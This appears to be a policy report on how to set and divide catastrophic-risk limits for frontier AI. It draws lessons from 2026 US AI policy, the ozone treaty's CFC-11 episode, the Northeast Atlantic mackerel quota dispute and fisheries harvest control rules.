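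Export controls are also poorly suited to limiting risk. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action as a ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Controls that depend on who uses a model do not directly limit the risk from Americans who misuse it, or from a model that does autonomous research inside the company that built it.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and calls the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The disagreement is largely about whether officials should have to follow known criteria. A system of shares would need such criteria even if nobody objected to officials acting without them.

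In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Audits could help outsiders check a developer's claims. But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that failed an audit would not be legally required to stop its work.

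State laws impose some binding duties. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Congress could replace such laws with weaker or stronger federal ones. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the bill would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

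The federal government would have advantages as a regulator. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and chemical weapons, and secure computing facilities. Intelligence agencies, for example, may know more than any company about how many groups want to carry out an attack. Outside experts in the ransomware study disagreed widely about that number. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's main duties, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on unstated prerequisites. An agency with the right to inspect a company would still need a method for measuring the company's risk.

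### China and the talks with Washington

China already requires companies to register many public generative AI services with the authorities before launch, so it can keep a service off its own market. These rules mostly concern content and were not designed to limit catastrophic risk. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Even if these standards were strict, they would apply to each system separately and would not cap total risk.

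The United States and China also discussed AI during the autumn. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries. A hotline could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, but it would not let either one inspect or stop the other's developers. For that, they would need something closer to the treaties that divide limits on other hazards among states.

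| Power | Companies acting alone | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the total | No | No | No | No |
| Assign shares | No | No | No | No |
| See whether developers comply | For their own models | Yes, by demanding documents and evaluating models | Partly, through voluntary access and state reporting laws | Partly, through registration |
| Stop a developer | For their own models | Within the European market | Yes, through export controls and pressure | Within China |
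| Bind newcomers | No | If they enter the European market | Unclear, because the framework is unpublished | If they offer public services in China |

The first two rows are marked "no" because nobody has a total risk target to enforce for frontier AI. The other rows record legal or practical powers, which a government may lack the staff or will to use.

### Few developers, but no single government

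One view is that central control of frontier AI is easier than it looks. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, and they need huge data centres that are hard to hide and depend on specialised chips. A regulator would have far fewer firms to watch than a food inspector does. The events of June 2026 support this view, since the US government got two companies to change their releases within a month without a new statute.

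The opposing view is that competing states will not restrain their own developers, and that no one can control models with open weights. Stratfor warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese developers win foreign markets. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

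American law may add another obstacle. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Whether model weights count as speech is also unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

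These obstacles matter more when more of the risk comes from developers and models that the regulator cannot control. If *T* is the total risk target and *U* is the risk from those sources, only *T* − *U* is left to divide. In the earlier scheme, *T* was 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, *U* was 2 × 10⁻⁵, and each of eight large developers had a share of 1 × 10⁻⁵. If *U* rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵, each share falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶, even though the eight developers did not cause the increase. If *U* rises above 1 × 10⁻⁴, the regulator would miss the target even if it shut down all eight developers.

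Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, a government that stops a dangerous closed model may gain only about that much time before an open model can do the same things. That could be enough to fix software flaws the closed model had found, but probably not to prepare a country for new biological weapons. The delay could be longer if the government also restricted the chips needed to train the open model, and would be shorter if a foreign company already had a closed model of similar ability.

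The case for central control is therefore strong for the newest closed models inside one jurisdiction but weak for the worldwide total. Governments already have some power to inspect developers and a real power to stop them, although the latter lacks published criteria in the United States and applies only within the EU market in Europe. If a single government could solve the measurement problems, it could also pass laws giving itself two of the missing powers, which are to announce a total for its own developers and to divide it among them. It still could not give itself the power to bind newcomers in other countries.

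## Sharing a limit between states: the ozone treaty and Atlantic mackerel

A government's powers mostly end at its border, but states can agree on limits that nobody could impose on them. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that has since ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The states that fish for mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic have tried for years to divide a sustainable catch, but they still have no agreement that covers them all. In both cases, experts could state the limit in tonnes, and every state would lose if they all ignored it.

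### How the ozone treaty sets each country's limit

The first chemicals the treaty covered included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

The negotiators set each country's limit as a percentage of its own past production and consumption, rather than working out a safe total and dividing it. For CFCs in industrialised countries, the reference year is 1986. The treaty first required these countries to return to their 1986 levels, and then to cut to half of those levels by the late 1990s.

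Nobody has to measure what happens to the chemicals after their sale, because the treaty defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, the reference substance. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 together count as 180 weighted tonnes. Suppose a country produced 100 weighted tonnes in 1986, imported 20 and exported 50. Its consumption was 100 + 20 − 50 = 70 weighted tonnes. A cut of one half would limit it to producing 50 and consuming 35.

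Developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person got more time. They had to freeze CFC consumption in 1999 at their average for 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. Industrialised countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

Members of the ozone treaty had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, unless the non-member could show it was keeping to the treaty's limits. A country that refused to join would therefore lose most of its suppliers if it had no CFC factories of its own, or most of its customers if it had factories.

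Members can also tighten the limits quickly. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member after six months, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members used the faster procedure to turn the planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Every member state of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

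### Unexplained emissions of CFC-11

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas that had been used mainly in foam. Old foam still leaked it, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and suspected unreported new production.

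The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of increases in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source of the rest remained uncertain, partly because there were too few monitoring stations to cover many other regions.

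The Chinese authorities inspected companies and closed illegal production sites. Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 showed that the emissions had fallen again. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their level before the rise.

Atmospheric measurements detected CFC-11 emissions that the treaty's own reporting missed. Members report their own production, and a government may not know about illegal factories or may choose not to report what they make. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so scientists in other countries could detect it without China's permission. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and its publication.

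### Mackerel quotas that add up to too much

Six coastal parties share the mackerel stock: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). Russia also fishes it, mainly in international waters. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on the largest total catch the stock can sustain.

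The parties have had no common set of quotas since 2010, so each declares its own. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) finds that the resulting catches have exceeded its advice by 39 percent on average. The excess has varied a lot from year to year.

| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Excess over advice |
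|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86 percent |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9 percent |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12 percent |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27 percent |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32 percent |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35 percent |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21 percent |

From 2019 on, the total catch was below the sum of the quotas every year. Overfishing did not require any fleet to exceed its quota, because the quotas added up to more than the advised catch. In 2023 they came to 152 percent of it.

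The dispute is largely about which years' catches should determine each state's share. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008, as more of the fish became available in its waters. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. Shares based on catches before 2006 would give both countries almost nothing, while shares based on recent catches would reward them for expanding their fishing without an agreement.

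In September 2025, ICES estimated that the mackerel stock had fallen below the level at which it reliably reproduces well. It advised a catch of at most 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 77 percent less than the expected catch for 2025. At a meeting that November, the EU proposed setting the total catch at the advised level, but most members of the regional fisheries body opposed this, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025).

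A month later, four of the six coastal parties made their own deal. IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) describes an earlier one among three of them, and Iceland now joined. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) of the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom sets a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026 and gives the four these shares of it:

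| State | Share of the total | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30.55 percent | 91,348 |
| Norway | 26.40 percent | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00 percent | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 10.50 percent | 31,396 |
| All four | 79.45 percent | 237,563 |

These four quotas alone add up to 36 percent more than the advised catch for everyone. They are also high compared with the four states' recent share of the catch, which was about 71 percent of the mackerel landed in 2024.

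The choice of 299,010 tonnes had some scientific basis. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that the Faroese government described it as following an ICES principle, and the ICES document lists it as one of several alternative scenarios. ICES estimated a 57 percent chance that the stock would be below its critical level in 2027 under that scenario, compared with 50 percent under its advice and 39 percent with no fishing. Accepting seven more percentage points of risk to soften such a steep cut could be reasonable, but the 57 percent estimate is for a total catch of 299,010 tonnes by all parties, and the agreement left only 61,447 tonnes of that for the EU, Greenland and Russia.

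The European Commission put Russia's 2026 quota at 67,548 tonnes in a statement republished by Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). That is more than the whole remainder. The EU had no part in the deal either. In a note to the Council of the European Union, *Rigorous defence of EU fisheries essential in pivotal Coastal States mackerel consultations* (2026), Ireland and five other member states repeated their regret that the four had excluded the EU and complained that its fleet's provisional quota was extremely low.

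### The right to object

The regional body is the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC). Its members are the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Russia, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroe Islands and Greenland. It can adopt catch limits for international waters by vote. Under its founding convention, however, a member that objects in time is not bound by the limit, and if three or more object, no member is bound. A member of the ozone treaty that loses a vote on faster cuts is bound by the result unless it leaves the treaty.

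NEAFC's reach is also limited, because boats catch most of the mackerel in national waters. International waters accounted for 25 percent of the catch in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024. Russia, by contrast, has historically taken about 90 percent of its catch there.

In June 2026 the other members adopted measures limiting Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, about 2 percent of the quota Russia had set itself. The measures also forbid the other members to refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or to take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to close their ports to boats carrying fish caught above the limit. Russia objected, but the measures took effect on 28 August, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

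In its statement, the Commission singles out Russia for years of overfishing. But according to ICES figures, Russia landed 84,526 tonnes in 2024, about 9 percent of the total, while Norway landed 250,186. Without any Russian fishing, the catch would still have been 10 percent above the advice. The measures may restrain Russia, but they do not resolve the larger disagreement among the other parties.

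### Better news for 2027, and the same shares

On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of up to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice its advice for 2026. The stock had risen to just above the critical level. Are Salthaug of Norway's marine research institute attributes the recovery to a large cut in fishing and a fair number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). The institute expected a 2026 catch of about 400,000 tonnes, roughly half the previous year's but still 2.3 times the advice for that year.

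The four states made a deep cut and the mackerel stock improved, but part of the improvement came from young fish that had hatched before the deal. Salthaug also warns of a 33 percent risk that the stock will fall below the critical level in 2028 even if everyone follows the new advice. It is therefore too generous to consider the four states' decision vindicated, as Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, does in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong 2026).

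The coastal states still lack a comprehensive deal despite the higher advice, and Gatt agrees that they need one. The four states' arrangement runs through 2028 unless they change it. If they adopted the advised 352,938 tonnes as the total for 2027 and kept their shares, they would take 280,409 tonnes and leave 72,529 for everyone else. If Russia then kept its 2026 quota, less than 5,000 tonnes would remain for the EU and Greenland, whereas EU countries landed about 158,000 tonnes in 2024. The four had planned for the coastal states to negotiate the 2027 total in October 2026, starting from these shares.

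### Why one agreement held

Several explanations for the difference sound convincing until one applies them to the other case.

CFC producers could sell replacements. DuPont, which made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to profit from them, and a ban would guarantee it a market. Mackerel fleets could catch other fish, but the nearest stocks have similar problems. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* describes overfishing of blue whiting and herring too. Shoppers can buy substitutes such as Chilean jack mackerel, but Norwegian and Scottish crews earn nothing from those sales. A substitute therefore helps most when the people giving something up can sell it. It doesn't guarantee compliance, though, and in the CFC-11 case some foam makers used the banned chemical despite having legal alternatives, apparently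 because it was cheaper.

The number of parties explains less of the difference between the two cases. The ozone negotiations were easier because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But the mackerel dispute has only seven parties, compared with nearly 200 in the ozone treaty, and any one of the seven can undo the others' restraint by raising its own quota.

Good measurement is not enough either. ICES has given annual scientific advice on mackerel throughout the dispute, and the parties mostly accept it as the starting point for their talks. ICES could show that the quotas were too high, but not whose to cut. The CFC-11 measurements were useful because China had already accepted a limit of zero, so there was nothing left to negotiate once scientists had traced the emissions. Measurement can also suffer when relations break down. Russia left ICES in December 2025, more than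 three years after its suspension (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*).

Penalties for staying outside an agreement seem to matter more. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions were central to the ozone treaty's success, because each new member made staying out more costly for the rest. There is some support for this in fisheries. In 2013 the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control, and lifted the ban a year later after the Faroes reduced their herring quota. Pressure from individual buyers has done less. Mackerel lost the Marine Stewardship Council's sustainability label more than five years ago, and catches stayed above the advised level every year for which ICES has figures. An advisory council for the EU fishing industry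 now wants the EU to use its position as the main market for mackerel, according to FiskerForum. That could work as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did, but only if the penalised states know what share they would have to accept.

Payments helped bring developing countries into the ozone treaty, and mackerel states similarly trade fish and access to waters. The four-state deal depends on a set of bilateral agreements. One of them allows Icelandic boats to catch 9,419 tonnes in Faroese waters, equal to 30 percent of Iceland's quota (Faroe Islands and Iceland, 2025). Such trades helped the four states agree, but nobody offered the EU enough for it to settle. Payment also doesn't guarantee that every firm will comply. Years before the illegal factories appeared in China, the Multilateral Fund had approved about $150 million for the country to close its CFC production.

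The ozone negotiators used 1986 as the baseline for industrialised countries. That year was already over, so none of those countries could raise its allowance by producing more. For developing countries, the baseline years of 1995 to 1997 were still to come when members chose them, and a country that expanded its use in those years got a higher limit. This flaw did not stop the treaty from working, because the limits were temporary. By 2010 every country's CFC limit was zero, regardless of its baseline.

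The deepest difference between the cases is probably that the ozone treaty phases chemicals out, while the mackerel states want to keep fishing indefinitely. States in a phase-out have to agree on how fast each will cut, but they don't need to agree on permanent shares. For the mackerel states, every percentage point of the catch that one of them concedes is a permanent loss.

The ozone treaty also required less sacrifice. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. A fishing state, by contrast, has an incentive not to cut its catch alone, because its competitors may catch most of the fish it leaves. If it normally gets a tenth of the catch and leaves 10,000 tonnes in the sea, it can expect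 to recover only about 1,000 of those tonnes later, before allowing for growth and natural deaths.

### Which of these features frontier AI has

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover much of the frontier. They may be able to agree on shares even though the seven parties fishing for mackerel could not. But open models that are only months behind would let other countries enter late, as Iceland and Greenland did with mackerel, and these newcomers would have no reason to accept shares based on an earlier period.

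Whether substitutes exist depends on the risk. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons is a good substitute for one that doesn't, since hardly any paying customer wants that help. But to reduce the risks from highly autonomous systems, developers would be giving up the ability they hope to sell. Fishing presents a similar problem, because the catch that brings in income also depletes the stock.

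A country that restrained its own developers would get some of the benefit, because an AI catastrophe at home could kill its own citizens. That makes its incentive closer to the one in the ozone case. But if the risk moves to a competitor's model, or the competitor uses the time to take the lead, its incentive is more like a fishing state's. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone.

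States could also imitate the ozone treaty's trade ban by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside an agreement. This would put strong pressure on countries that depend on imported chips, but less on a country that can make its own. Beijing would probably see a ban that began before China had joined as an attempt to hold China back. Members could also promise chips or computing time as a reward to countries that accepted limits.

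Any baseline would be contentious. Shares based on past computing power would lock in the American lead. A future reference year would be worse, because it would give each country a reason to build as many data centres as possible before then. The current talks between the United States and China have not reached any question this specific.

Even if states agreed on all this, they would still have to decide what to count. Both agreements divide a quantity rather than a probability. In the mackerel case, the states argue over tonnes, and ICES separately tells them the risk to the stock at each total catch, such as 57 percent for 299,010 tonnes. The states don't have to work out how much of that risk to assign to Norway or any other country.

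For AI, the natural quantity to limit is advanced chips. Few factories can make them, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could plausibly count most of the chips. But nobody can fill the role of ICES by estimating how likely a catastrophe is for a given number of chips. A chip's contribution to the risk depends on whether it is used for, say, weather forecasting or unsupervised AI research, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it.

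The relation between chips and ability also changes. Li's estimates imply that the capacity to run AI agents per unit of raw computing power rose by about 77 percent in a year (4.6 divided by 2.6). A treaty that froze raw computing power at its starting level could therefore still have allowed much more agent activity as owners replaced old chips with better ones. The ozone treaty's procedure for tightening limits by majority vote would help countries correct for this, but with a right to object like NEAFC's, the country with the most to lose could opt out of each correction.

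Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the air samples from South Korea and Japan, because neither a training run inside a legitimate data centre nor a copied set of model weights leaves a trace in the atmosphere. States would need to let inspectors into the buildings or accept monitoring devices on the chips. Detection would have to be faster too, because a forbidden training run might take a few months and its results could be impossible to withdraw, whereas the ozone layer could recover from six years of illegal emissions.

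States might do better to set some limits at zero, as the ozone treaty eventually did. A ban on a defined activity, such as releasing the weights of a model that has failed an agreed test of whether it can help someone make biological weapons, needs no baseline or shares. The parties would still have to agree on the test and who runs it, but neither could complain that the other had received a larger allowance.

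## Rules that adjust the total when it is unknown: fisheries harvest control

The mackerel states disagree about how to divide the catch, and nobody knows the right total. Scientists can only estimate how many fish there are, and a catch that was sustainable ten years ago may be too high today. Many fisheries managers therefore agree in advance on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns the latest estimate of the stock into an allowed catch. When the estimate falls, the limit falls too, without new negotiations about how cautious to be. A regulator of frontier AI who could not work out a safe total might use a similar rule.

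### From biomass to catch

Spawning-stock biomass is the total weight of fish old enough to reproduce. Fishing mortality, *F*, is the rate at which fishing kills fish. At *F* = 0.191, fishing would kill 1 − exp(−0.191), or about 17 percent, of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) points out that managers control only fishing mortality directly. They can influence the size of the stock, but natural changes in a single year may outweigh the effect of fishing.

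The rule also uses two fixed levels of biomass, a limit point and a higher trigger point. Below the limit point, the stock is likely to produce fewer young. Managers start to reduce fishing when biomass falls below the trigger point. For mackerel, ICES set the limit point at 3.07 million tonnes, the lowest biomass that had produced plenty of young fish. It multiplied this by exp(1.65 × 0.179), or about 1.34, to get a precautionary level of 4.12 million tonnes, which is also the trigger. If the stock is estimated to be at the trigger, there is about a 5 percent chance that it is actually below the limit point.

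For long-lived fish, the 2022 version of the ICES rule has three clauses:

- **Full rate:** at or above the trigger, fish at *F*ᴹˢʸ, the rate that gives the largest catch in the long run.
- **Proportional cut:** between the limit point and the trigger, multiply *F*ᴹˢʸ by biomass and divide by the trigger.
- **Recovery:** if the proportional cut would leave the stock below the limit point at the end of the forecast, reduce fishing until the forecast reaches that point. If no reduction is enough, or the forecast depends heavily on assumptions, advise no catch at all.

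*F*ᴹˢʸ for mackerel is 0.191. The rule sets *F* at 0.191 when biomass is 5 million tonnes, 0.167 at 3.6 million and 0.144 at 3.1 million. Below the trigger, the catch falls faster than the stock because fleets take a smaller fraction of fewer fish. At 3.1 million tonnes, biomass is 25 percent below the trigger and the catch is about 43 percent lower than it would be at the trigger.

### Which clause produced the mackerel advice

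In September 2025 ICES estimated the mackerel stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below both the trigger and the limit point. The proportional cut gives

*F* = 0.191 × 2.74 / 4.12 ≈ 0.127

ICES forecast the result of fishing at this rate in 2026, along with several alternatives.

| Basis for 2026 | *F* | Catch (tonnes) | Biomass in 2027 (million tonnes) | Chance of being below the limit point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
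| Same catch as 2025 | 0.36 | 755,143 | 2.59 | 79 percent |
| Proportional cut | 0.127 | 299,010 | 2.96 | 57 percent |
| Recovery | 0.072 | 174,357 | 3.07 | 50 percent |
| No fishing | 0 | 0 | 3.22 | 39 percent |

The proportional cut would have left the stock below 3.07 million tonnes, so the recovery clause applied and the advice was 174,357 tonnes. The four states that chose 299,010 tonnes instead had applied only the proportional cut, which under the 2022 text is only for stocks above the limit point.

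Their figure had more scientific support than this suggests. The forecast depends on how many young fish will join the stock, and ICES's experts disagreed about which past years to base that estimate on. According to the *MIRIA preparatory meeting statement* (2026) from the Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), which advises the EU on these fisheries, an expert working group used the years from 2014 onwards and found no scientific reason to change that. The group drafting the advice started from 2017, which left out three relatively good years. PelAC says this lowered the advice by 42 percent, from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357. PelAC accepts the final figure but objects to how ICES reached it.

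ICES says that more than 40 percent of the 2027 biomass would be fish whose numbers it had to assume. Under the 2022 wording, a forecast that sensitive to assumptions might have justified advising no catch, but ICES revised its guidelines for depleted stocks in March 2025. Even after agreeing on a formula, people could still argue about caution by disputing the inputs.

The advice for 2027 shows that a small change in the biomass estimate can greatly change the advised catch when the stock is near the limit point. Havforskningsinstituttet estimates the 2026 biomass at 3.2 million tonnes, about 17 percent more than the 2025 estimate, yet the advised catch doubled, probably because the stock was back above the limit point and the proportional cut applied again. The estimate was also about 18 percent higher than ICES's forecast a year earlier had implied for a catch of around 400,000 tonnes.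 The stock is still well below the trigger, and Strong reports a forecast of only 3.34 million tonnes for 2028.

Some of the fishing states want a less strict rule. In June 2026 the UK, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes asked ICES to test rules under which *F* never falls below a fixed minimum, with minimums ranging from 0 to 0.1 (*Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*, 2026). At 0.1, fleets could keep taking roughly a tenth of the fish each year however small the stock became. That would spare crews a complete closure, but fishing would exceed the standard rule's level by the most when the stock is weakest.

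### A buffer that grows with uncertainty

US fisheries managers deal with uncertainty more explicitly. Their scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, which is the catch that corresponds to *F*ᴹˢʸ. The true limit could be higher or lower, so managers choose an acceptable chance of exceeding it, called *P*\*, and reduce the catch to match:

allowed catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(*zσ*)

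Here *σ* is the uncertainty of the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has a probability of *P*\* below it. When *P*\* is 40 percent, *z* is −0.253.

| Uncertainty (*σ*) | 45 percent chance of overfishing | 40 percent chance | 25 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

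When managers accept a 40 percent chance of overfishing, they allow 91 percent of the estimated limit for a well-studied stock, where *σ* is 0.36, and 78 percent when *σ* is 1.0. *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) explains how the Pacific council's *σ* was derived by comparing successive assessments of the same stock and measuring how much their estimates of past biomass differed. *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) examines how uncertainty changes as an assessment gets older. If *σ* rose from 0.36 to 1.0 while nobody reassessed the stock, the allowed catch would drop from 91 to 78 percent of the estimated limit. Reducing the limit as an assessment ages is a gentler alternative to the expiry dates considered earlier for AI assessments.

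Comparing assessments cannot reveal a mistake they all share. In ICES (2024), the limit point for mackerel was 2.0 million tonnes and the trigger was 2.58 million. A year later, ICES changed its assumptions, mainly about how many mackerel die naturally, and raised its estimates of both the stock and the limit point. Anyone who compared the new biomass estimate of 2.74 million tonnes with the old trigger would have thought the stock was healthy.

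*P*\* also leaves out how far the catch might exceed the limit. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* warns that choosing *P*\* alone does not give managers enough information about all the risks. If two fisheries both accept a 40 percent chance of overfishing, the chance that the catch is more than double the true limit is about 1.5 percent in a fishery where *σ* is 0.36, but 17 percent in one where *σ* is 1.0.

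### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Before adopting a rule, managers can test it through management strategy evaluation. Scientists build many computer models of the fishery that differ in things they are unsure of, such as how many young survive. In each model, they generate survey data with realistic errors, apply the rule using only those data, as in real life, and remove the resulting catch from the simulated stock. They repeat this over simulated decades. Managers then look for a rule that performs acceptably across the plausible models, even if another rule would do better in the model they think most likely.

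The best-known results are for southern bluefin tuna. In 2011, when the spawning stock was at about 5 percent of its unfished size, the commission that manages it adopted a tested rule. Scientists had adjusted the rule to give the stock a 70 percent chance of reaching 20 percent of its unfished size by 2035. By the 2023 assessment the stock was at about 23 percent, and the yearly catch limit had risen from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026.

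The rule was not responsible for all of the recovery. The commission's members had already cut catches before adopting it, and southern bluefin take around ten years to mature, so many of the fish behind the recovery hatched before the rule set its first limit. The rule did keep catches low enough for those fish to mature. The commission had chosen an earlier rule in 2005 but never put it into effect, because reviews the next year indicated large unreported catches over many years, which meant that scientists had tested the rule with misleading data.

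In 2022, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a rule for Atlantic bluefin that had been tested in simulations. In a decision guide, ICCAT (2022) asked member governments, rather than scientists, to choose the objective for the stock, how often to reset the catch limit, and which rule to use. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022), who designed the adopted rule, found that one adjustment reduced swings in the catch limit by about 25 percent while barely worsening the other results. Without simulations, members might have assumed that steadier catches would do more harm to the stock.

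NOAA Fisheries reports that at the same year's negotiations over tropical tunas, members again failed to agree on a revised deal and carried forward the existing limits. A rule agreed in advance avoids such deadlock over the total, although the tropical tuna talks also concerned how to divide the catch.

ICCAT's rule can also be set aside in "exceptional circumstances", such as when a stock behaves outside the range treated as plausible in the simulations, or when data that the rule needs are lost. Scientists check for such circumstances each year, and ICCAT has listed none since 2023.

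### When the rule fails

A biased assessment does the most damage below the trigger, because the error enters the calculation twice. If scientists overestimate biomass by 25 percent, the rule gives a fishing rate that is 25 percent too high, and they apply that rate to a stock they think is 25 percent larger than it is. The allowed catch is then about 56 percent too high (1.25²). ICES (2025) says that its assessment of whiting in the Celtic Sea and nearby waters tends to overestimate biomass and underestimate fishing mortality, but this bias did not affect its advice because the stock was far below its limit point.

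The collapse of cod off Newfoundland shows how an indicator can mislead until it is too late. In the 1980s, scientists estimating the size of the stock relied heavily on how much cod commercial trawlers caught per hour. The trawlers kept finding the remaining concentrations of fish, so their catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and did not lift the moratorium until 2024.

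Sometimes the estimate is good enough but cutting the catch doesn't help. Baird Maritime's *Stock decline prompts zero catch recommendation for North Sea horse mackerel* reports that ICES found no catch level, including zero, at which the stock would grow by 2027. PelAC says that Celtic Sea herring has not recovered after more than ten years of zero-catch advice and little fishing. ICES (2025) finds that many stocks in the Celtic Seas are declining because fewer young fish are joining them, despite a decade of lower fishing mortality.

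Governments can also ignore the result. ICES based its 2014 mackerel advice on a management plan, but fleets caught 39 percent more than the top of the advised range. For 2026, Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026) reports that EU states first followed the advice to cut catches by 70 percent. In March they settled for a 48 percent cut because other countries had not agreed to the deeper one. According to the European Commission (2026), the coastal states' quotas added up to about 108 percent of even this higher total, before counting Russia's.

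### Three candidate indicators for AI

No regulator has tried a harvest control rule for AI, so the application to AI here is inferred from fisheries, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Fisheries rules work best when the indicator declines before the stock collapses, managers can cut fishing in time, and the fish can recover. An AI rule would need an indicator that gives early warning, a way to act on it quickly, and harm that people can undo if regulators act too late.

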